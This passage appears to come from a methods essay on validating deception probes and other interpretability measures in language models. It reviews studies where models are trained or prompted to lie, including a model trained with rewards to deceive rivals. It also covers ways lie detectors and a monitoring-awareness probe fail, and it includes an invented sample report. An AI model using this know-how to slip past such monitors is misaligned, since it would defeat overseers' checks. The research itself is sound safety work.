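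On these models, the instruction-pair probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which is close to guessing, compared with 0.85 for lies that a prompt had asked for. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe catches and the share of honest replies it does not flag. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so part of the problem was a threshold that no longer suited the scores. Balanced accuracy was still only 0.50 when Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an ordinary model keep the secret about gender, so training the belief into the model was not the main cause.

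### What 2,000 probes show about the training prompt

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested which part of the instruction-pair method most affects probe performance. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the pair of prompts, the training facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt pair explained 71.0%.

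They then compared prompt pairs, keeping everything else fixed. Each of 16 pairs described one kind of deception, such as white lies, concealment or forgery. Another 34 pairs expressed the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty in different words, and seven control pairs described harmless behaviour such as joking. They tested the probes on ten datasets, including five from MASK.

| Probe | How they chose it | Mean AUROC |
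|---|---|---|
| Original prompt pair | In advance | 0.689 |
| Best single probe | By its results on held-out samples from three of the ten datasets | 0.721 |
| Best match for each dataset | By its results on that same dataset | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect intent to deceive, that there are several kinds of this intent, and that developers should use a probe suited to the kind they are worried about.

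The figure of 0.797 comes from choosing the best match after seeing the results, which is why the paper calls it an oracle. On each of the ten datasets, a matched probe beat the original, but this could happen by luck alone. If the 16 probes and the original were equally good, the best of the 16 would beat the original on a given dataset 16 times out of 17, and on all ten about 55% of the time, treating the datasets as independent.

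A probe is more likely to score best by chance on a small dataset. One dataset has only 54 samples, and Natarajan and colleagues held out 50 samples from it to choose the best single probe. If the 54 include those 50, only four were left for the comparison.

Luck doesn't fully explain the result, though, because the probe that did best on a random half of a dataset also came first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. The mean AUROC of probes chosen this way, measured on the other half, would be a fairer figure than 0.797.

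The gap between 0.721 and 0.797 also exaggerates the benefit of matching. The best single probe was chosen using only three datasets, while the matched probes were chosen with hindsight on all ten. A fairer comparison would use the single probe with the highest mean over the ten.

One dataset, MASK's questions about known facts, accounts for 30% of the total gain over the original probe. The AUROC on it rose from 0.374 to 0.697. Because 0.374 is below chance, reversing the original probe's scores would raise the AUROC to 0.626, so most of the improvement on this dataset came from correcting the sign of the scores.

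Cooney and colleagues trained the instruction-pair probe on the more varied prompts from this work and tested it on 31 models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for the original prompts. It did better on some models and much worse on others. This suggests that a wider mixture of prompts won't produce a good general probe, though it doesn't test matched probes.

**Several kinds of deception, or a method effect.** The share of variance that a factor explains depends on how much the researchers vary it. Natarajan and colleagues wrote 57 prompt pairs but tried only three layers, so the 70.6% partly reflects the variety of their prompts. That figure also doesn't show whether the prompts pick out different kinds of deception or the probes are sensitive to wording, which would be a method effect.

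The deception probes don't cluster well by kind of deception. Natarajan and colleagues correlated the probes' scores and found five clusters. One contains only the seven control probes, another contains only the "counterfeit" probe, and the other three contain the remaining deception probes. The "counterfeit" prompt tells the model to make up fake sources or evidence, and the "forgery" prompt tells it to fabricate details or evidence. These instructions are nearly the same, but their probes are in different clusters.

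"Forgery" instead shares a cluster with white lies, evasion, exaggeration, false alarms and tricks. The probes in this cluster correlated at about 0.85 on average. In four of the six prompt pairs, the honest prompt asks for a plain, precise or direct answer, so the probes may agree because they all detect directness, which would be a method effect.

Natarajan and colleagues also tested the probes on 16 artificial datasets, one for each kind of deception, with prompts worded differently from the training prompts. The matching probe was among the top three for eight of the 16 datasets, compared with about three expected by chance. This is evidence against a pure wording effect. But the labels in these datasets also come from instructions, so a probe could do well by detecting an instruction to exaggerate, for example, rather than any intent to deceive.

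The 34 general pairs could help distinguish between the explanations, because they change the wording without changing the kind of deception. If their AUROCs vary as much as those of the 16 specific pairs, wording is enough to explain the variance. If only the specific pairs' AUROCs vary widely, that would favour the explanation that there are several kinds of deception. If a probe trained on a control pair, such as the one about jokes, detects lies in a dataset as well as the matched probe does, the match has little to do with deception.

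A cleaner experiment would use several differently worded prompt pairs for each kind of deception. In a multitrait-multimethod matrix, the kinds of deception would be the traits and the wordings would be the methods. Two probes for concealment with different wordings should then agree more with each other than with similarly worded probes for exaggeration. The current design doesn't allow this comparison because it has only one wording for each kind.

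A third explanation is that the ten datasets don't share a labelling scheme. In one, researchers instructed the model to deceive, while MASK's labels mostly come from comparing the model's replies with its beliefs. Changing the prompt may shift a probe from one scheme towards another. In one MASK example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson whose instructions allow it to leave out or play down information, but it answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The original probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the overt-lie probe may depend more on whether the statement is correct. If so, the original probe responds to situations that call for deception and the overt-lie probe responds to falsehood, rather than each detecting a different kind of deception.

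### When the truth and the expected answer are the same

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, September 2026) showed that training labels can push a probe's AUROC far below 0.5, which can look like evidence that a model is hiding the truth. In the paper's game, the prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the bit and tell a rival the opposite value.

When the model talks to an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same. A researcher who trains a probe only on these cooperative conversations will therefore get the same probe whether they label each example with the true bit or with the expected answer. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

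With a rival, the two labels are always opposite, and therefore

AUROC for the expected answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A final-layer probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth in conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. By the formula, its AUROC for the expected answer was 0.994. A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, labelled with the true bit, scored 1.000 for the truth on the same activations, so they still contained the information that the first probe ranked backwards.

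The identical labels make this reversal possible but don't guarantee it. In two other models, which gave every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, cooperative probes had AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. Testing a probe on more cooperative conversations doesn't show whether it will reverse. Jayabahu reports two probes that were both perfect with allies in the same setting but had AUROCs of 0.080 and 0.986 with rivals.

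The mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, as well as labelled lies, so separating the labels may not account for all of its advantage. It may also read a copy of the bit from the prompt. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, the mixed probe was at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers. This is evidence against simple copying, but the models in that version lied less consistently. The remedy also requires labelled examples of the model lying, which developers may not have before they catch it lying.

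Instruction-pair probes face a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model lies at rate d₀ when told to be honest and at rate d₁ when told to deceive, with equal numbers of each. The labels "told to deceive" and "lied" then agree at the rate

γ = ½[(1 − d₀) + d₁]

In Jayabahu's game, Llama-3.1-8B lied to rivals 11.8% of the time when instructed to be honest and 68.8% when instructed to deceive. Its behavior therefore matched the instruction 78.5% of the time on average (γ = 0.785). The mismatches make it possible to test whether a probe tracks the instruction or the behavior. Gemma 2 9B obeyed both instructions every time (γ = 1), so it can't be used for this test. Researchers can calculate γ without training a probe, so it would be easy to report.

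Jayabahu also trained instruction-pair probes on inserted replies that never mentioned the bit and so could not be lies. The probes still distinguished the two instructions, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new games and new wordings, so a probe can score well on this task even when there are no lies to detect.

### Role-play and confounder tests

Von Klinski and colleagues ran a broader test in the same month. They collected 8,916 replies from three models, each answering both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They then tested whether eight earlier probes ranked true replies above false ones.

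Most of the probes did well at first. But every true reply followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers therefore placed both replies after the character's prompt. They also built three confounder tests. The true answer is the less likely one in the first, contradicts a character's private belief in the second, and breaks an instruction in the third. For example, the prompt in the third test might require square brackets, and the probe has to rank a correct "(13)" above an incorrect "[11]".

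The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, with one earlier probe for each labelling scheme.

| Training label | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Correct answer breaks the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to deceive (instruction pair) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Stated something false (simple facts in a chat) | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Stated something it knows is false (read after asking "did you lie?") | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
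| Described itself as deceptive ("yes" or "no" to "are you being deceptive?") | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.956 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both replies had the same prompt, the instruction-pair probe fell below chance, which suggests that it had relied heavily on the prompt. The probe trained on simple facts barely changed. All the earlier probes failed the bracket test except the self-description probe, which is hard to interpret. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reversed its direction because this worked better in their experiments, but with the different prompts used here, the reversed direction ranked most false replies above true ones.

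The low scores with a shared prompt are failures only if replies are labelled by the assistant's usual beliefs. If they are labelled by the character's beliefs, the true reply is the insincere one, and the "did you lie?" probe's AUROC becomes 1 − 0.328, or 0.672. The probe is unlikely to be simply following the character's beliefs, because it scored 0.993 on the private-belief test. Its low score on the bracket test suggests that it tracks obedience to instructions instead. Obedience can't be the only confounder, since in Gemma 4 31B the same probe passed all three confounder tests but scored 0.171 with the shared prompt.

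The new probe learned from simple facts and from examples where the prompt orders the model to answer wrongly. The labels always follow the facts, so the probe can't succeed by detecting obedience. This is similar to Jayabahu's remedy of training on both allies and rivals. Because of this training, the probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say. But its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence.

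Even that score doesn't show that the probe detects lies rather than falsehoods. The researchers dropped every question that the ordinary assistant answered incorrectly. In the remaining data, a reply is false exactly when it contradicts the assistant's belief, so those two labels also always match. Questions on which the model is sincerely wrong would separate them.

An audit tested a related safety probe that was meant to detect whether a model believes someone is monitoring it. The probe's AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.50 when the auditor deleted one tag from the prompt. Deleting a random passage of the same length made almost no difference. The auditor concluded that the probe was detecting the text of the prompt rather than the model's awareness.

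The audit shows that the perfect score depended on the tag, but the conclusion goes further. The tag was also how the model could tell whether it was being monitored. Deleting it would remove a real belief as well as a superficial cue, so even a valid probe would fall to 0.50. A better test would give the model the same information in other words, and a valid probe should still work. Alternatively, the test could keep the tag but tell the model that it means nothing, which should make a valid probe stop working.

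### Whether a detector needs to find an intention

Better labels might not be enough if the model contains nothing for a probe to find. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* argues that strategic deception is an intentional state. Calling a model deceptive in this sense means saying it has beliefs about the world, what other people think, and how they will react. Interpretability research describes the model's algorithm instead, and there is no guarantee that a single variable in it corresponds to the intention.

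In the simplest case there is such a variable, and the essay mentions the refusal direction as a possible example. But a model might also build deception out of simpler states, represent it in several overlapping ways, or have no separate representation of it. In a chess program that searches through possible moves, the information that one move is better than another is in the search as a whole rather than in any one number. Looking for the deception variable could then be like visiting all of Oxford's colleges and libraries and asking where the university is, an example the essay takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

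Readers replied that a detector can be very useful without a full account of intentions. One suggested looking for cases where a model believes a fact and says the opposite. If that catches every intentional lie, it should also catch strategic deception. One of the essay's authors doubted that all beliefs are as easy to find as the belief that Paris is in France, and said that a judgement that a safeguard is adequate would be harder to find. A model could also deceive without lying in this sense, by saying what the user wants to hear without registering whether it is true.

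The same author conceded that a probe trained on labelled examples of a particular bad behaviour may not need to solve the problem. This is a substantial concession, since all the probes in this section are trained that way. But it still requires someone to define the behaviour, and a definition of lying again involves belief.

Cooney and colleagues similarly distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The weak hope is that a detector helps catch bad behaviour alongside other methods, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying. The strong hope is that it supports confident claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that the model has no hidden goal. They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one far beyond current methods.

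The argument about intention mainly counts against the strong hope. A probe that responds to general misbehaviour can still be a good alarm, as long as developers test it on the behaviour they want to catch and call it an alarm for that behaviour. They also need to know how much of that behaviour it catches at a tolerable rate of false alarms, which AUROC doesn't show. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents that use tools, with labels based on judgements of the agents' behaviour. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%.

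## Deciding what the disagreement means

If two measures attribute a capability to different components, and the difference remains after checks for noise, analysis settings and redundant circuits, the researcher still has to decide what it means. Choosing whether to call a probe a lie detector or only an alarm is one example. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) noted in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that the scores alone can't settle this kind of question.

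### Five verdicts

| Verdict | Evidence that favours it | Mistake it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Split the capability in two | Each measure agrees with other measures of its own half, and different components matter for each | Inventing a new capability whenever two measures disagree |
| Keep the capability and reject one measure | One measure follows something irrelevant, such as reply length, while the other agrees with independent measures | Rejecting whichever measure gave the unwelcome result |
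| Treat the measures as parts of a composite | The definition of the capability includes both parts, and there is a reason for their weights | Hiding opposite results in one score |
| Narrow the claim to one measure | The effect is solid, but nothing connects it to a broader capability | Returning to the broad term in the title or abstract |
| Withhold judgment | The intervals are wide, or the study lacks a control that could separate the explanations | Treating the lack of a verdict as a sign that the measures agree |

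Cronbach and Meehl allow researchers to split a construct such as anxiety into types, but require fresh data afterwards because the new theory may fit only the peculiarities of the sample that prompted it. Yin and Steinhardt's split of in-context learning partly meets this requirement, because Kapl and colleagues found the same pattern in models they had trained themselves. But both teams ran nearly the same tests. A harder test would check a new prediction, such as whether function vector heads also matter when the worked examples are scattered through ordinary prose.

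When two measures disagree, researchers may be tempted to keep the older or more familiar one even when it is worse. In Cronbach and Meehl's history of temperature, people first judged heat by touch, and thermometers gained some trust because their readings agreed with it. Observers also agreed well with one another on thermometer readings, which revealed more regular patterns, such as nearly constant melting points. Touch then became the less trusted measure.

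Finding a fault in one measure doesn't show that the other is right. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes two main faults: a measure can be too narrow and miss part of the construct, or it can measure something irrelevant. He thinks every assessment has both faults to some degree. For instance, few-shot accuracy on word pairs is narrow, and the token-loss difference can rise just because an ablation damages early predictions.

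Sometimes neither the theory nor the measure has enough support to justify doubting the other. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a theory that predicts paranoid patients will give certain responses to an inkblot test, and a study that doesn't find those responses. The result shows that the link between theory and test is unreliable, but not whether the theory or the test is wrong. Withholding judgment is reasonable as long as the researcher names an experiment that could settle the question.

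### Reflective and formative constructs

Whether a composite makes sense depends on how the capability relates to its measures. A reflective construct causes its measures. Edwards (2011), in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*, gives the example of how much autonomy employees feel they have at work, which influences how they rate statements such as "Making my own decisions". In symbols,

xᵢ = λᵢξ + δᵢ

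where ξ is the construct, xᵢ is the score on measure i, λᵢ is the strength of the construct's effect on that score, and δᵢ is everything else that affects it, including noise. If the scores and the construct are standardised and the δ terms are unrelated, two measures should correlate at λ₁λ₂. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. A correlation of only 0.10 would mean that at least one of the two strengths is 0.32 or lower, so at least one measure barely reflects the construct.

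A formative construct is instead built up from its measures:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

Here η is the construct, each γ is the weight of one measure, and ζ stands for unmeasured contributions. The usual example is socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and occupation. A pay rise increases a person's status without changing their education, so the measures need not correlate. Low agreement alone therefore doesn't refute a formative construct.

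Low agreement isn't evidence that a construct is formative either. Edwards points out that the measures may just be poor measures of a reflective construct. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, warns that researchers often infer the type of construct from the correlations, when they should decide the type first. It is useful to ask what dropping one of the measures would do to the score. Dropping a question about autonomy makes the score less precise, but dropping income from socioeconomic status changes what the score means.

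The claim that induction heads explain in-context learning in general is reflective, because it treats in-context learning as one ability that underlies both few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference. Disagreement between the two measures therefore counts against it. A researcher who calls in-context learning a composite only after seeing the scores is not testing the claim but changing it to avoid that evidence. Refusal is a better candidate for a composite, since a developer could decide in advance which kinds of request a model should decline and how much each kind matters.

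Composites can also hide the most important finding. Antonoplis (2022), in *Studying Socioeconomic Status*, reviewed 152 psychology articles and found 147 ways of measuring socioeconomic status. About 80% of the articles never defined it. In 2016, Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, while those with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. Income and education therefore give opposite results as measures of status, and a composite of the two could hide this. Antonoplis recommends studying social and economic conditions separately, which amounts to splitting the construct.

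The same thing would happen with attention heads. Suppose ablating one group of heads removes 30% of the few-shot gain and none of the token-loss difference, while ablating another group does the reverse. A composite that weights the two measures equally would give both groups 15%, hiding the difference between function vector heads and induction heads. It could still be the right score for a developer who wants to remove heads from a model that has to do both jobs, since the weights would then reflect how much each job matters.

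Edwards rejects formative measurement and would measure each part reflectively. *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) argues the opposite. Publishing the separate scores alongside any composite avoids much of the problem, because readers can then undo the weighting.

### Three views of what makes a measure valid

The same evidence can lead to different verdicts because researchers disagree about what validity is.

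For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations among constructs and observations. They imagine a test that may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career goals. The high correlations fit the theory of anxiety, and the negligible ones count against the rival idea that the test measures academic ambition. When a prediction fails, the researcher can doubt the measure, the network or the experiment, depending on which has the least support. Changing the network also changes the meaning of the construct.

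Messick applies validity to what people conclude from a score and what they do with it, including the social consequences. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, develops this into a way of arguing that a score can be used for a stated purpose. The researcher writes out each step from the score to the decision, with its assumptions, and then checks whether the steps are plausible. On this view, a few-shot score could be valid for choosing between two models but not for choosing which heads to disable.

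*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. By this definition, a bathroom scale is valid for weight, because weight moves its mechanism, but not for height, however closely height and weight correlate.

### Freiesleben's defence of the network

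Freiesleben (2026) argues in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that Cronbach and Meehl's account suits language models best. He thinks Borsboom's account demands too much, because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than just behave in ways that resemble it. Interpretability researchers might find such a property inside a model, but so far they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition. He objects that Messick and Kane explain which conclusions a score supports but say little about what it measures. Kane accepts that theoretical constructs usually need a nomological network.

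Freiesleben also argues that AI researchers can test a much richer network than psychologists can, because it is easier to run the same model on many tasks than to test the same people on many constructs. He would specify the network before building a benchmark. If the results then conflicted with the network, he would often doubt the benchmark first.

That last piece of advice works only if the theory has more support than the measure. Freiesleben's main example is reasoning, for which he borrows a well-tested theory of human abilities. In-context learning has no comparable theory. In *The Measurement Revolution*, a review of AI-generated measures in economics, Dell and Rambachan (2026) note that when a theory is weak, a mismatch may come from an error in the theory. The assumption that few-shot accuracy and the token-loss difference come from one ability had little independent support,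 so it is reasonable to give it up.

The strongest reply from the causal side is that a pattern of correlations rarely picks out one property. In *Validity and Truth* (2003), Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh point out that a score usually rises with many properties, so if correlation were enough for measurement, every test would measure almost everything to some extent. Freiesleben answers that a real cause would produce correlations, so a matching network is at least necessary. But rival explanations that predict the same correlations would also meet that condition.

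This reply is stronger for attributions than for benchmarks, because interpretability researchers can intervene on the model. But an ablation still does not meet Borsboom's standard, because it shows only that a head affects a score, not that the head implements in-context learning or that in-context learning is a single property.

Critics say that Messick and Kane's account covers too much for anyone to apply. Shepard (2016) replies that Kane's approach solves this by identifying the claims that most need checking. Messick treats the consequences of testing as part of the network, so his account extends Cronbach and Meehl's more than it competes with it. The stated use of a measure also helps determine how much evidence is enough, which a network doesn't do. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, applies a similar principle to psychological research with language models. Using a model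 to sort text may require only evidence of accuracy and reliability, while claiming that a model simulates anxiety also requires evidence about what its answers mean.

Freiesleben's case is most convincing for deciding what to call a capability, since researchers can use existing data to test a network before anyone has settled on a use or found a mechanism. It is less convincing for crediting a component with that capability, because researchers can run causal tests and have little reason to rely on correlations.

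### Three verdicts on in-context learning

| View | Question about the two measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cronbach and Meehl | Do the scores behave as one ability would? | Split the capability and keep both measures |
| Messick and Kane | What will someone do with the score? | Keep the measure that suits the use |
| Borsboom | Does the same property cause both scores? | Reject the token-loss difference and withhold judgment on few-shot accuracy |

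On Cronbach and Meehl's view, a single ability should depend on mostly the same attention heads, whichever measure is used. In the larger models it doesn't, although each measure gives consistent results. This favours splitting the capability, as Yin and Steinhardt did.

On Messick and Kane's view, a measure can be judged valid only for a stated use. A developer who wants to stop a model from learning a harmful task from examples should use few-shot accuracy, preferably on harmful tasks, and ignore the token-loss difference. A developer deciding how much background text to put in a prompt needs to know how predictions improve with length, so a loss-based measure is relevant, and accuracy after ten word pairs is not. The view is less helpful in basic research, where nobody may have a use in mind yet.

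Borsboom's requirement that the measured property cause differences in the score is the hardest to meet. The token-loss difference fails it as a measure of context use because damage to early predictions alone can change the score. Few-shot accuracy has a better candidate cause, the task information in function vectors, but it also depends on recognising the set of possible answers. Researchers would have to separate the two before saying which property the score measures.

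None of the three views supports the unqualified claim "induction heads are the mechanism of in-context learning". They differ on which measures to keep, so a paper that calls its measure "valid" should define the term.

### Reporting only the measurement

Researchers could skip all this and report only that ablating certain heads lowered few-shot accuracy by some number of points, without mentioning in-context learning. Such a report is hard to dispute, and many papers would be better if they stayed closer to it. It is also the best fallback when the evidence for a broader claim is weak.

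As a general policy, though, defining each capability by the test that measures it has a serious drawback: two measures could never disagree about the same capability. Borsboom and colleagues show in *Validity and Truth* that if a construct is nothing more than the expected score on a test, then every test is valid and each one defines its own construct. Accuracy after five examples and accuracy after ten, for instance, would be two separate capabilities.

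Cronbach and Meehl discuss a version of this policy that merges two measures when they predict the same things. They argue that one measure can safely replace another only if the two correlate so highly that neither has reliable variation of its own. Otherwise, researchers must either keep every measure separate or ask what the measures have in common.

A list of measurements also gives little guidance about new cases. Cronbach and Meehl describe a personality scale on which hunters who had carelessly shot someone scored higher than other hunters. High school dropouts and professional actors also tended to score high. A description of behaviour that covers all these groups is hard to write, yet clinicians who knew the scale could predict such results from a rough idea of the personality behind it. Interpretability researchers similarly want to know what a head will do on untested prompts.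 Even the description "few-shot accuracy on word pairs" covers prompts that were not in the experiment.

### Judging a measure only by its usefulness

A developer might object that a probe that works as an alarm needs no further validation, because only usefulness matters. For some purposes this is right. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who tests applicants with blocks and cares only whether the score predicts something valuable. Dell and Rambachan likewise accept that an opaque measure may be fine when prediction is the only goal.

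Cizek argues in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* that what a score means and whether to use it are separate questions that need different evidence. A measure can therefore be useful as an alarm even if its name misdescribes what it measures, and a valid measure can be useless for a particular decision.

Developers can't always observe usefulness directly. The labels they use to grade a deception probe, for example, come from another measure. If that measure's validity is also in doubt, checking it against a third measure raises the same question about the third. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" to describe relating every standard to a more ultimate one.

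A probe that has been useful may also stop being useful. Some of Jayabahu's probes worked perfectly with allies but ranked the truth backwards with rivals. Knowing what a probe responds to helps a developer predict when it will fail. If the developer plans to disable a component, that component has to cause the behaviour, not just predict it.

### A decision procedure

Researchers should complete the first two steps before they see the scores.

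1. State the type of construct. If dropping a measure would only make the score less precise, treat the capability as reflective. If it would change what the score means, treat it as formative.
2. List which scores should rise and fall together, which should not, and what result would count against each measure. If the claim will guide a decision, name the decision.
3. Check the reliabilities, baselines and controls. If the intervals allow opposite conclusions, or a missing control could explain the result, withhold judgment and name the experiment that would settle it.
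4. For a formative capability, check that the choice of parts and weights has a justification apart from the scores. If it does, report the composite together with its parts. If it doesn't, or if the parts support opposite conclusions, split the capability.
5. For a reflective capability, check whether one measure fails its predictions while the other passes. If so, reject the failing measure for this capability.
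6. If each measure agrees with others of its own kind but depends on different components, split the capability and test the new definitions on fresh data.
7. If no other verdict has enough support, narrow the claim to the measure.

The researcher then has to check the wording. The test in *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, a page on the Mechanistic Validity site, is whether the number supports the sentence at the level of the sentence's claim. Even a label can claim too much. Activation patching alone doesn't support calling heads "name-movers", because that label is a claim about a procedure. "Function vector head" carries a similar risk when a reader takes it as a full account of what the head does.

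### A model report

Cronbach and Meehl ask test developers to report their proposed interpretation, how well they think the evidence supports it, and the evidence and reasoning behind that view. The example below does this for a contested attribution in a model with 1,024 heads. All the numbers are invented.

| Entry | Report |
|---|---|
| Contested claim | These 20 heads are the mechanism of in-context learning |
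| Heads | Top 20 by function vector score, leaving out any in the top 20 for induction |
| Intervention | Replace the heads' outputs with their averages over task prompts |
| Prompts | Word-pair tasks that played no part in choosing the heads, and ordinary text for the token-loss difference |
| Type of construct, stated in advance | Reflective: one ability should affect both measures |
| Intact model | Accuracy of 10% without examples and 60% with ten; token-loss difference of 0.40 nats |
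| Effect on few-shot accuracy | Falls by 22 points (95% interval 18 to 26), or 44% of the gain from examples |
| Effect on token-loss difference | Falls by 0.02 nats (−0.01 to 0.05), or 5% |
| Baseline: 100 random sets of 20 heads from the same layers | Median falls of 3 points and 0.01 nats; 95% of sets between 0 and 7 points, and between −0.01 and 0.04 nats |
| Comparison: top 20 induction heads, with the same exclusion | Falls of 4 points and 0.15 nats |
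| Reliability of single-head effects | 0.72 for accuracy and 0.65 for token-loss difference |
| Correlation between the measures across heads | 0.15, or 0.22 after correcting for unreliability |
| Verdict | Split, provisionally, until a repeat in another model |
| Permitted sentence | "In this model, averaging out these 20 heads lowered ten-example accuracy on new word-pair tasks by 22 points, compared with a median of 3 for random sets, and had no clear effect on the token-loss difference." |
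| Result that would reverse the verdict | In another model, both groups of heads lower both measures by similar shares |

Noise can't explain the low correlation, because with these reliabilities two measures of the same thing would correlate at about 0.68. The comparison with induction heads matters as much as the random baseline, because it shows that a small group of heads can change the token-loss difference. Without that comparison, the evidence would favour narrowing the claim instead of splitting the capability. The permitted sentence includes the words "no clear effect" because the interval includes a fall of 0.05 nats, an eighth of the intact model's token-loss difference.
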